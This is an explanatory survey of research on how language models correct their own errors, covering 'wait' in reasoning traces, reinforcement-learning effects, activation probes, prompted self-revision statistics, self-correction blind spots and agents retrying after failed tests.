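In the steering experiments, Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answers only when researchers had disturbed them. Reasoning models routinely go back on their own steps without interference. Before answering, such a model writes a long chain of reasoning, called a *trace*, in which words like "wait" and "hmm" often announce a change of course. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted 36 uses of "wait" in one solution by OLMo-3, an open model.

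### Rewarding only the final answer

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company DeepSeek made by training a base model with *reinforcement learning* (RL). RL adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the rewards depended on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. They did not depend on which steps were wrong or whether the model revised any.

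The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model solve the same problem several times and compares the solutions:

advantage = (reward of this solution − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight solutions are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the correct solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. If both correct solutions went back to correct a mistake and the wrong ones didn't, going back becomes more common. But anything else the two correct solutions share also becomes more common, and going back becomes less common if solutions without it succeed more often.

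*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own report on the model, tracks ten words that three experts picked as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "check". Their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek described the model's new ability to reconsider as an "aha moment". The increase is weaker evidence of reflection than it looks, because the list also includes "but" and "however". The model's answers also grew longer during training, so all ten words had more chances to appear.

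### How much was already in the base model

Several groups soon objected that base models reflect on their answers before any RL. Kou and colleagues asked more narrowly where the word "wait" comes from. They examined 18 models trained with RL directly from base models that didn't use the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 models still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces adopted the word.

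OLMo-3's developers publish the model at every stage of training, which makes it possible to track when it starts using the word "wait". The rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 uses per 1,000 tokens during mid-training, when the data began to include reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning later raised it from 4.9 to 12.4.

RL can also remove the word "Wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions full of sentences beginning with "Wait", and then applied their own version of GRPO. The word's frequency fell from 7.52 per 1,000 tokens to zero in a sample of three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. A separate run with a much higher length limit gave nearly the same result, so the model hadn't dropped the word just to fit within the limit.

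RL therefore seems to amplify or erase a habit much more often than it creates one. The study's RL runs used models with at most 32 billion weights, so it is still unclear whether the same is true of R1-Zero, which is far larger. One of the 18 models picked up "wait" during RL, perhaps because its base model had seen some reasoning traces. A model can also go back on a step without writing "wait", although Kou and colleagues found no similar phrase taking its place.

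### Whether "wait" responds to errors

To find out whether OLMo-3 writes "wait" in response to errors or only out of habit, Kou and colleagues gave it the beginnings of solutions in two versions, one correct and one with an arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. They summarised the difference with a standard measure of detection:

d′ = z(share with "wait" after an error) − z(share with "wait" after correct steps)

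Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of 0 means the word doesn't distinguish errors from correct steps at all.

| OLMo-3 | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| After RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

Errors make "wait" more likely, and RL strengthened the link. RL also made the model slightly quicker to stop when nothing was wrong. The test covers only arithmetic errors that researchers planted, and it doesn't measure whether the model fixed them.

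### Inside the model before it stops

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for what triggers backtracking in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason like R1. They averaged the model's activations from shortly before it backtracked, subtracted its overall average, and used the difference to steer the model. This vector worked best when they took the activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, which is usually around the start of the previous sentence.

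They then ran the same traces through the original Llama, which doesn't backtrack, and computed a vector from its activations. This vector pointed in a similar direction to the reasoning model's own vector (cosine similarity 0.74, where 1 means the same direction) and made the reasoning model backtrack about as often. Neither vector made the original Llama backtrack. Fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing direction to a new behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues suggest something similar about chat training, which they think connected refusals to an existing representation of which names are familiar.

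It isn't clear what the direction represents. It doesn't directly raise the score of "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract than the word. In unsteered text, Ward and colleagues found it active in many places where the model didn't backtrack, and inactive in some where it did. It may be one of several triggers. They also found that adding random noise to the activations made the model write "wait" more often while the text stayed coherent. This could mean that the model responds to internal disturbance, which the steering experiments on Llama-3.3-70B had left open as a possibility. Ward and colleagues did not follow this up.

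"Wait" also introduces behaviours other than backtracking. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found a small set of features that raise or lower the word's probability. Intervening on these features led to different kinds of reasoning, including starting over, recalling a fact, expressing doubt and double-checking.

Difficulty may be part of what sets it off. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Aha Moments*, compared four R1-style models with ordinary chat models of similar size on logic and number puzzles. At the start of each sentence, they compared the probability of conversational openers such as "Wait" and "Hmm" with that of plain ones such as "First" and "Calculate":

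score = log(probability of conversational openers / probability of plain openers)

The score rose as difficulty increased in both kinds of model, but its average exceeded zero only in the R1-style models. A score above zero means that conversational openers are more likely than other openers.

Yang and colleagues also report that R1-style models separate easy from hard puzzles in early layers and blur the difference in later ones. They suggest this helps the models treat hard problems as simpler ones. The evidence for this is thin. Their measure of separation runs from −1 to 1, and the values for the R1-style models all lie between −0.045 and 0.007, so the difficulty levels hardly form separate groups in any layer.

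### Signs of an error that the text doesn't mention

A model might represent an error internally before it writes "wait", or without ever writing it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested five models on problems whose context contained an inserted error. A linear probe on the activations detected the error almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98, but its output did not predict whether the error would reach the final answer. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the probe worked as well as before, but accuracy on the corrupted problems fell to 1.2%.

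The probe may be picking up text that looks out of place, as Garg and Beck's probe did with damaged prompts. The model's own mistakes are harder to detect. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that activations at the first reasoning step predicted whether a solution would fail, with an AUC of 0.787, and of 0.686 in a 7-billion-weight R1-style model. There may be no error yet at the first step, so this probe could be measuring how hard the problem is for the model. The paper's subtitle describes the signal as "diagnostic, not causal".

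To stop a failing trace in time, a monitor would need to detect where the trace went wrong. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) looks for the step after which a trace can no longer recover. Researchers can estimate where that step is by letting the model continue many times from each step and counting how many continuations reach the right answer. This is too slow for everyday use, so a probe that found the step directly would be valuable.

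### How often going back changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They marked each point where a trace gave a possible final answer and counted the text between consecutive answers as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections either kept a correct answer or repeated the same wrong one. The share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%.

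That share is low partly because many of the answers were already right and needed no correction. A fairer measure includes only answers that started out wrong. Kang and colleagues report this for two smaller models they fine-tuned, which replaced a wrong answer with a correct one about 4% to 6% of the time.

Corrections can be useful even when they are rare. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On the 2025 problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, its accuracy fell by 5.8 points.

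The method also misses every correction that comes before the first answer. Suppose a model works out 17 times 24, writes that 17 times 4 is 58, corrects this, and then gives a total of 408. Kang and colleagues would record a correct first answer and no correction. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the answer, which tends to jump at some point in the trace. A "wait" before the jump usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning, while one after it usually double-checks a finished result. The figures from Kang and colleagues mostly describe this double-checking. This may be why they found more reflection on easy problems, while Yang and colleagues found more reflective wording on hard ones, where much of the trace goes into reaching a first answer.

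d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in the trace. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO, and had GPT-4o identify traces in which a model dropped one approach for another. On MATH-500, their 7-billion-weight Qwen model did this in only 1.5% of traces. Of those, 28.2% ended in a correct answer, compared with 66.1% of the others.

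This doesn't show that changing course does harm, because models may change course more often on hard problems. In the smallest Qwen model, the gap was 18 points overall and 8 points when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. Even the 8-point gap doesn't establish harm, because a model that changes course only when something has gone wrong will do so mainly in attempts that are already failing. Those attempts will end badly more often than the rest even if every change of course improves their chances. To measure the effect, researchers would have to take traces that are about to change course, block the change in half of them, and compare the results.

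d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro call these shifts symptoms of unstable reasoning and not a mechanism for self-correction. Their data support the first claim better than the second. They also found that a prompt to reconsider raised the smallest model's accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%, though it turned 23,500 right answers into wrong ones along with 50,574 corrections. Forcing the word alone does less. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that adding "Wait" after a finished answer left most answers unchanged. Some models wrote "Let's re-check this" and then repeated the same solution.

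The share of real changes may be higher outside mathematics. On rebus puzzles, where pictures and letters stand for a phrase, *AhaPro* (2026) found that 21.1% of apparent aha moments in English traces and 47.5% in Chinese traces involved a real restructuring of the problem. Such figures depend heavily on who labels the traces. In a small blind test by Kou and colleagues, revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% of sentences over OLMo-3's RL training according to human labellers, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% according to one of two AI judges.

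The most favourable result comes from models that reason in their activations and write no trace. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which option the model favoured at each internal step as it answered multiple-choice questions. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one option for at least three steps and later switched permanently to another. These cases were 34% more accurate than the rest, and 52% of the switches ended on the right answer. The abandoned option was usually the wrong one that most resembled the question, which suggests the model had started from a superficial match. As with the written traces, though, the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without the switch.

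### Training models to correct themselves

RL on final answers makes correction more common only as a side effect, if at all. Before reasoning models were widespread, Kumar and colleagues tried to train correction directly with a method called SCoRe, described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The model answers a problem and then gets a standard request to look for mistakes and answer again, without being told whether the first answer was right.

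One way to teach a model to correct itself is to fine-tune it on pairs of wrong and corrected answers. Models trained this way became good at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs, but worse at correcting their own than they were before fine-tuning. One reason is that the mistakes in the training examples differ from those the model makes after fine-tuning. Another is that a model can do well on such examples by giving its best answer first and then hardly changing it.

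SCoRe instead uses RL on the model's own attempts, in two stages. The first stage rewards correct second answers while a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. This prevents the model from putting all its effort into the first answer and then repeating it. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress between them:

bonus = α × (reward of second answer − reward of first answer)

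If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the model receives a bonus of α for fixing a wrong answer, a penalty of α for making a correct answer wrong, and neither if the score stays the same.

On a set of competition mathematics problems, a model trained with SCoRe was 4.4 points more accurate on its second answers than on its first. It fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 9.5% for the original model. It improved more at leaving correct answers alone, as revisions that made a correct answer wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%.

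Later work on reasoning models confirms that examples of corrections are not enough to teach a model to correct itself. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on traces for the same 6,000 problems and varied how many of the traces contained a successful correction, from none to all. The models' chance of correcting a wrong answer showed no upward trend. Similarly, when McKenzie and colleagues trained a small model to restart under steering, it restarted more often but no more successfully. Kang and colleagues also compared two model families before and after RL, which didn't do much better. In the smaller model, first answers improved by 7.7 points, and the reflections that followed contributed only 0.1 points more. The model seems to have learned mostly to avoid errors rather than to correct them.

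The timing and form of the examples may matter. In *How to Learn From Mistakes on Grade-School Math Problems*, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained small models from the start on artificial problems whose solutions contained wrong steps, each immediately followed by its correction. These models became more accurate than others trained on the same amount of error-free text. Lightly fine-tuning models on the same kind of data after error-free training did not bring the same benefit.

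*Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) uses fine-tuning to teach a model to backtrack. Its training examples go down a wrong path and then step back, but the model isn't trained to produce the wrong step. A search procedure then uses the learned backtracking signal to return to an earlier step and try another. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) treats the frequency of backtracking in the training examples as a setting to tune.

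Developers can use the same idea for safety. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to write a reset marker after an unsafe beginning and then start again with a safe reply. In Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe replies fell from 6.1% to 1.5%. Software can use the marker to identify and discard the abandoned text, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku's late refusal left its first sentence in the answer. This protects the user only if the software holds the text back until the model has had a chance to reset.

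### Answer thrashing

Training can also leave a model with a tendency it can't overcome by correcting itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes *answer thrashing*, in which the model wavers between two answers to a problem.

In the published example, the model has to find the area of a triangle. It reaches the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but writes 48. It flags the error, works out 24 again, and writes 48 again. It comments, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and later attributes the error to a demon. After several more rounds, it derives 24 again but gives 48 as its final answer.

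The cause was an error in the training data. The problem's answer key listed 48, so during RL the model had earned more reward for 48 than for the correct 24. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong answer keys. An attribution graph traced the answer 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. A second tool, which describes activations in words, gave the explanation "the standard answer is 48". Both results support Anthropic's view that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

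This failure differs from the paper title that Haiku attributed to Karpathy, where nothing in the text contradicted the mistake. Opus 4.6 had the right answer in its context several times and wrote that 48 was wrong. It detected the error and worked out the correction, but each new attempt to write the answer used the same weights, which favoured 48. Unlike the interference that researchers applied to Llama in the steering experiments, this bias came from the model's own training, so nobody could switch it off during the conversation.

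Anthropic observed thrashing during training. It did not see this kind of distressed reasoning in ordinary trial use and doesn't expect it to be common there. The published account traces a single transcript, so it doesn't show how often the model gives a memorised answer despite its reasoning, or how often its reasoning overrides that answer without visible struggle.

### When the learning takes place

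During RL, a wrong answer changes the model's weights, which affects how it handles later problems. This is learning from an error, but what the model learns depends on the reward. Because the update applies to a whole solution, it may teach the model to avoid a mistake or to go back after making it. If the answer key is wrong, as in the triangle problem, training penalises the model for being right and teaches it the mistake.

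Once training ends, a model's weights stay fixed. One saved version of OLMo-3 writes "wait" after 73.7% of planted errors, and that rate would not rise however many errors the model caught in other conversations.

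## Asking a model to check its own answer

Reasoning models revise earlier steps unprompted. A user can also ask a model for intrinsic self-correction, which means checking its finished answer without outside help.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used what became the standard test. The model answers a question. A second prompt asks it to review its answer and report any problems, and a third asks it to answer again using that review. The researchers then compare the accuracy of the first and last answers. Some later studies combine the review and the new answer in one step.

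### Gains that came from the answer key

Earlier studies had reported large gains from this kind of revision, and Huang and colleagues reproduced them. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% in at most two rounds of revision. But the procedure checked every answer against the answer key and stopped once the answer was right, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

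Under this rule, even random guessing looks like self-correction. Each question has five options. Suppose a program replaced every wrong answer with a random other option, then guessed again from the remaining three if that was also wrong. It would fix half of the errors and raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, almost as large a gain as GPT-3.5 achieved.

Without the answer key, self-checking lowered accuracy. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on the same questions after two rounds. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo, and all three lowered its accuracy. They think the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to check its answer pushes it towards one of them.

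They found two other flaws in earlier tests. First, one study had reported that revision improved scores from 44.0% to 67.0% on a writing task with constraints, but its request for feedback described the task more fully than its first prompt did. With a better first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before revision and 75.1% after. Second, the tests didn't account for the extra model calls that revision takes. Those calls could instead be used for *self-consistency*, which means having the model answer several times and choosing the most common answer. With nine responses per GSM8K problem, debate between copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0%, while self-consistency reached 88.2%.

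In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied similar standards to research published up to May 2024. They call a test unrealistic if it uses the answer key, and unfair if the revision has help, such as a search engine, that the first answer could also have used. They found no reliable evidence that prompting a model for its own feedback improves its answers in general, though it did on a few unusually suitable tasks. Revision worked better with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning. The review predates SCoRe, which trains correction directly. They conclude that producing useful feedback is the difficult part.

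### When revision pays

Whether revision helps depends on the accuracy of the first answers (a), the share of wrong answers that revision fixes (c), and the share of right answers it makes wrong (h).

accuracy after revision = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the wrong answers that become right. Subtracting a gives the change in accuracy:

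change = (1 − a)c − ah

This is zero at the break-even accuracy, a = c / (c + h). Revision helps when a is lower than this and does harm when it is higher.

Suppose a model fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. If it gets 800 of 1,000 questions right at first, revision fixes 40 of the 200 wrong answers and spoils 40 of the 800 right ones, so accuracy stays at 0.80. If it gets 900 right, revision fixes 20 answers and spoils 45, and accuracy falls to 0.875. If it gets only 500 right, accuracy rises to 0.575.

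Self-checking can help a weak model and harm a strong one even if both fix the same share of their wrong answers (c) and spoil the same share of their right ones (h). To raise accuracy, c must be more than nine times h for a model that starts at 90% accuracy, and more than 99 times h for one that starts at 99%. If checking stops as soon as an answer matches the correct label, h is zero and accuracy can't fall.

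### Results from 2026

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) states the same relationship and measures it in 29 open-weight models. The tasks were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (judging which causal claims follow from a set of correlations). Revision lowered accuracy in just under half of all tests: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

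In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) got better results with five models, several of them more recent. They chose tasks on which they expected a second look to help, including SAT logic puzzles, the reasoning benchmark BBEH, and multiple-choice questions from the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

The counts in the two studies give the following values. The first five rows use results from Stav and colleagues, and the last three use results from Zhang.

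| Model and task | First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed (c) | Right answers spoiled (h) | Break-even accuracy | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, SAT | 60.7% | 58% | 0.7% | 99% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | 88% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34% | 34.5% |
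| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 14% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48% | 4.2% | 92% | 86.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35% | 5.4% | 87% | 88.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27% | 2.5% | 91% | 92.2% |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus fixed 27 of its 99 wrong answers and spoiled only 31 of its 1,220 right ones, but it still lost four answers overall. Haiku spoiled three quarters of its right answers on HLE and still ended up with a higher score, because it had so few right answers to lose. A gain at low accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge its own work. (Haiku's gain on HLE was also too small to be statistically significant.)

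The largest gain on GSM8K also calls for some caution. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, although revision made 19% of its right answers wrong. A first score of 17.4% is very low, since GPT-3.5, an older model, scores 66% on a harder selection of similar problems. The second pass may have mostly made up for a poor first attempt, which is the flaw Huang and colleagues found in earlier work.

The wording of the request also affects c and h. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same first answers on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it the least. Pushing models harder to switch made them spoil more additional answers than they fixed.

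Zhang could check only two of the GSM8K results, those for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and OLMo-3-7B, against the full records. The other rows from this study are based on summary counts, and the tests did not all use the same procedure.

### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

SAT puzzles are the best case for self-correction. Each puzzle is a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false, such as "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C". The model has to find values that satisfy every condition. In this example, setting A and C to true and B to false works. With 20 variables, there are more than a million possible combinations, but checking a proposed solution takes only one pass through the list, and a failed condition shows where the error is.

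All five models improved on SAT. The weakest, Mistral Large, rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 97% to 100%. Four of the five changed fewer than 1% of their correct answers to wrong ones. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, only two of the five improved significantly.

BBEH contains many kinds of task, so Stav and colleagues had two other models rate each task on how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it needs. Gains from revision were larger on the more verifiable tasks (rank correlation 0.65) and on those that need more reasoning (0.54). On tasks with low ratings for both, such as recommending a film, revision did little or made the answers worse. This pattern fits the SAT results, though verifiable tasks could differ from the others in ways the ratings don't measure.

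The study did not compare revision with self-consistency using the same amount of compute, so we know that revising a SAT solution helps, but not whether it helps more than solving the puzzle again. This matters less than usual for SAT, because a short program can check each attempt with almost no compute.

Revision can also make text less offensive. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Mao and colleagues repeatedly asked a model with 7 billion weights to avoid toxic language. Toxicity fell over several rounds and then levelled off. But the baseline did not include the request, so the model may just have been following a new instruction. When the researchers inserted an immoral instruction between rounds, the model's activations immediately moved towards toxicity, which fits this explanation. The method can still help users who want inoffensive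 text, but the result doesn't show that the model recognised a mistake.

### Detecting, locating and fixing an error

A model may fail to correct an answer because it doesn't notice that the answer is wrong, can't find the faulty step, or can't repair that step. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested these abilities separately in older models, using 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Li collected each model's wrong answers and asked the model whether each solution was correct. In separate tests, Li asked the model to correct the solution, with or without the model's own guess about where the error was.

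| Model | First accuracy | Errors | Detected | Fixed without a hint | Fixed with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |

Claude 3 Haiku fixed more of its errors than it detected, probably because being asked to correct an answer made it solve the problem again. Detection rates are also hard to interpret when every solution is wrong. A model that called every solution wrong would score 100%, and Li does not report how often the models rejected correct ones.

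The paper's main claim is an *accuracy-correction paradox*, in which the most accurate model fixed the smallest share of its errors. Li attributes this to strong models making fewer but "deeper" errors. GPT-3.5 classified 62% of its own errors as calculation mistakes, while DeepSeek classified most of its own as logic mistakes or misreadings of the problem. Put more simply, a strong model has already solved the easy problems, so its remaining errors are on the hard ones.

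The evidence for the paradox is weak. DeepSeek fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%) without hints, and the 95% interval, from 6% to 35%, overlaps those of both other models. The models also labelled their own errors, and a model that misunderstands a problem may not classify its mistake correctly. Li states that hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek fixed more errors with hints (8) than without them (5).

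In results from Stav and colleagues, the share of errors fixed on SAT generally rose with accuracy, from 50% in Mistral Large to 100% in Gemini 3 Pro. On the open-ended part of BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro was again the most accurate but fixed the smallest share of its errors, about 9%. The paradox may therefore hold for some tasks, but it isn't a general rule. Even where it doesn't hold, a strong model has less to gain from revision because it has fewer errors to fix.

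A model can fail to detect any of its own errors. In one of Zhang's tests, OLMo-3-7B got only 533 of 1,319 GSM8K problems right, but when asked whether to keep or change each answer, it never chose to change one. The software counted unclear replies as decisions to keep the answer, but the model explicitly chose to keep 869 answers, at least 336 of which must have been wrong.

Knowing that an answer is wrong is not enough to correct it either. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave eight small models their own failed solutions together with the right answers, and asked them to write hints for themselves that did not contain the answer. When the models retried the questions with these hints, accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points. Some of that gain could come from trying again, since the models retried only questions they had got wrong. All eight had 8 billion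 weights or fewer, so larger models may do better.

### Missing an error in its own text

A model may be able to correct an error and still leave it standing in its own answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by inserting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message asks what 1 + 1 is and gives the answer as 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the wrong answer stands at the beginning of the model's own reply. The model then continues from there. Tsui compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two cases:

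blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text / accuracy with the error in the user's text)

If a model corrects 80% of errors in the user's text but only 28% of the same errors in its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't write out long reasoning. The errors ranged from mistakes in trivial sums to faulty steps in longer solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

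Researchers had planted these errors, and a model's own errors were much harder to catch. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they could have caught at least a few of the errors they had missed. But they still missed most of the errors when these were presented as the user's, so the blind spot explains only a small part of the failures in this test.

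Tsui proposes that the blind spot comes from training data. Most examples in ordinary instruction datasets contain no words such as "wait" or "however", whereas reasoning datasets contain many. To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, nearly all on subjects other than mathematics. The blind spot shrank by 76% across three sets of mathematical errors. This is good evidence that training on reasoning traces can reduce the blind spot, though it doesn't prove that their absence caused it. The model also remained poor at correction, reaching the right answer only 36% of the time when its own solution to a GSM8K problem contained an error.

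A second explanation is that the model represents its own text differently from the user's. Tsui measured the average difference in activations at the last token of an error between errors in the user's text and errors in the model's own. Steering Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B along this direction, towards user text, made them correct more of the errors in their own text. Random directions of the same size generally had little effect. A direction computed from one set of problems also worked on others, so it probably doesn't encode only the content of particular errors.

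However, the two cases also differ in where the correction has to come. The model can correct an error in the user's message at the start of a new reply, but to correct its own text it has to break off in the middle of one. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of this position from the effect of who seems to have written the error. Claude 3.5 Haiku's late refusal suggests that position matters, since refusal became much more likely once the model could start a new sentence. Because of this difference in position, the blind spot doesn't directly predict how models perform in the standard test, where a new message asks the model to check an earlier reply.

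Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% without any training. It barely moved the activations along the direction Tsui had found, so there seem to be at least two ways to trigger a correction. But every answer in this test contained an error, so the test couldn't show whether "Wait" also makes models change correct answers. In the experiments by Kou and colleagues, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" after about a quarter of correct steps, so a prompt that always adds the word could cause needless changes.

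Tsui suggests passing an answer to a second model, which would treat the error as someone else's. This can help only if the second model doesn't make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority did not always choose it.

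### Revising only doubtful answers

Revising only doubtful answers can turn a net loss into a gain. In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 answers were right, and revising all of them lowered that number by 25. If a filter instead picks out 80 doubtful answers, half of them wrong, revision with the same c and h fixes 8 and spoils 2, for a gain of 6. Revision now helps because the filtered group's accuracy is well below the break-even point.

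Zhang trained small classifiers to choose which answers to revise, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the selected ones raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the classifier blocked the useful revisions and left accuracy at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't show that every classifier was tested on questions it had not been trained on. The classifiers also learned from answers marked as right or wrong, so the ability to choose came partly from outside the model.

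Asking a model how confident it is may not be a good substitute for asking it to check its answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short texts and asked them to match each text to its author's age and gender. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, with an average confidence of 88%. After seeing the right answers, it often explained its mistake well and attributed it to its own stereotypes, so a good explanation after the fact is poor evidence that a model could have found the error by itself. Lee used only three texts, chosen to contradict stereotypes, so confidence may be more informative on ordinary questions.

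### What current models show

Kamoi and colleagues describe OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, as one of the first products able to correct itself. In Tsui's tests, reasoning models had little or no blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces did slightly better on GSM8K errors in its own text (91.6%) than on the same errors in the user's (88.9%). When its own text contained an error, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without a reasoning trace and 89.4% with one. Qwen's weights were the same in both modes, so much of the difference depends on whether the model is writing in the mode where it normally checks its work.

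These models do much of their correcting before they give a first answer, so a later request to check it has less to improve. The Gemini Pro models in Stav and colleagues' study improved at least slightly on every benchmark. On BBEH they gained between one and two points, and revision changed at most 3.5% of right answers to wrong ones. In 2023, GPT-4 also started from a high score on GSM8K, but it lost 4 points in the first round. The tasks differ, but the general claim that models can't correct their reasoning without outside help no longer holds.

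Revision can still spoil right answers, however. On HLE, it spoiled 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right answers and fixed 16% of its wrong ones, for a net gain of only about one point. Revision did slightly more harm than good for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, but Zhang's limit on reasoning length had cut off about half of the model's first attempts, so a longer limit could change both its initial accuracy and the effect of revision.

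Lee tested the most recent models in these studies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not ask them to revise their answers before revealing the truth, so c and h can't be calculated from the results. Developers can measure both on a few hundred questions with known answers from their own task. The set needs to include questions the model initially gets right to show how often revision makes a correct answer wrong.

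## Trying again with a record of the failure

A model that checks its own answer gets no new evidence about whether the answer was right. An *agent*, a model that works through a task in steps and can use tools, often does get new evidence, for example when it runs its code and sees a test fail.

### One wrong date in four settings

Suppose an agent has to export a list of invoices. It writes 4 March 2026 as 04/03/2026, and a test fails because the project uses the form 2026-03-04. The agent reads the error message, changes the format and passes the test. Its next task is to export a list of deliveries from the same project, and the instructions don't mention a date format.

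If the next task comes in the same conversation, the failed code, the error message and the fix are all still in the context. The weights haven't changed, but every forward pass can use those lines, so the agent will probably put the year first. It might also copy the wrong format from its first attempt. The record lasts until the conversation ends or the software cuts older text to make room.

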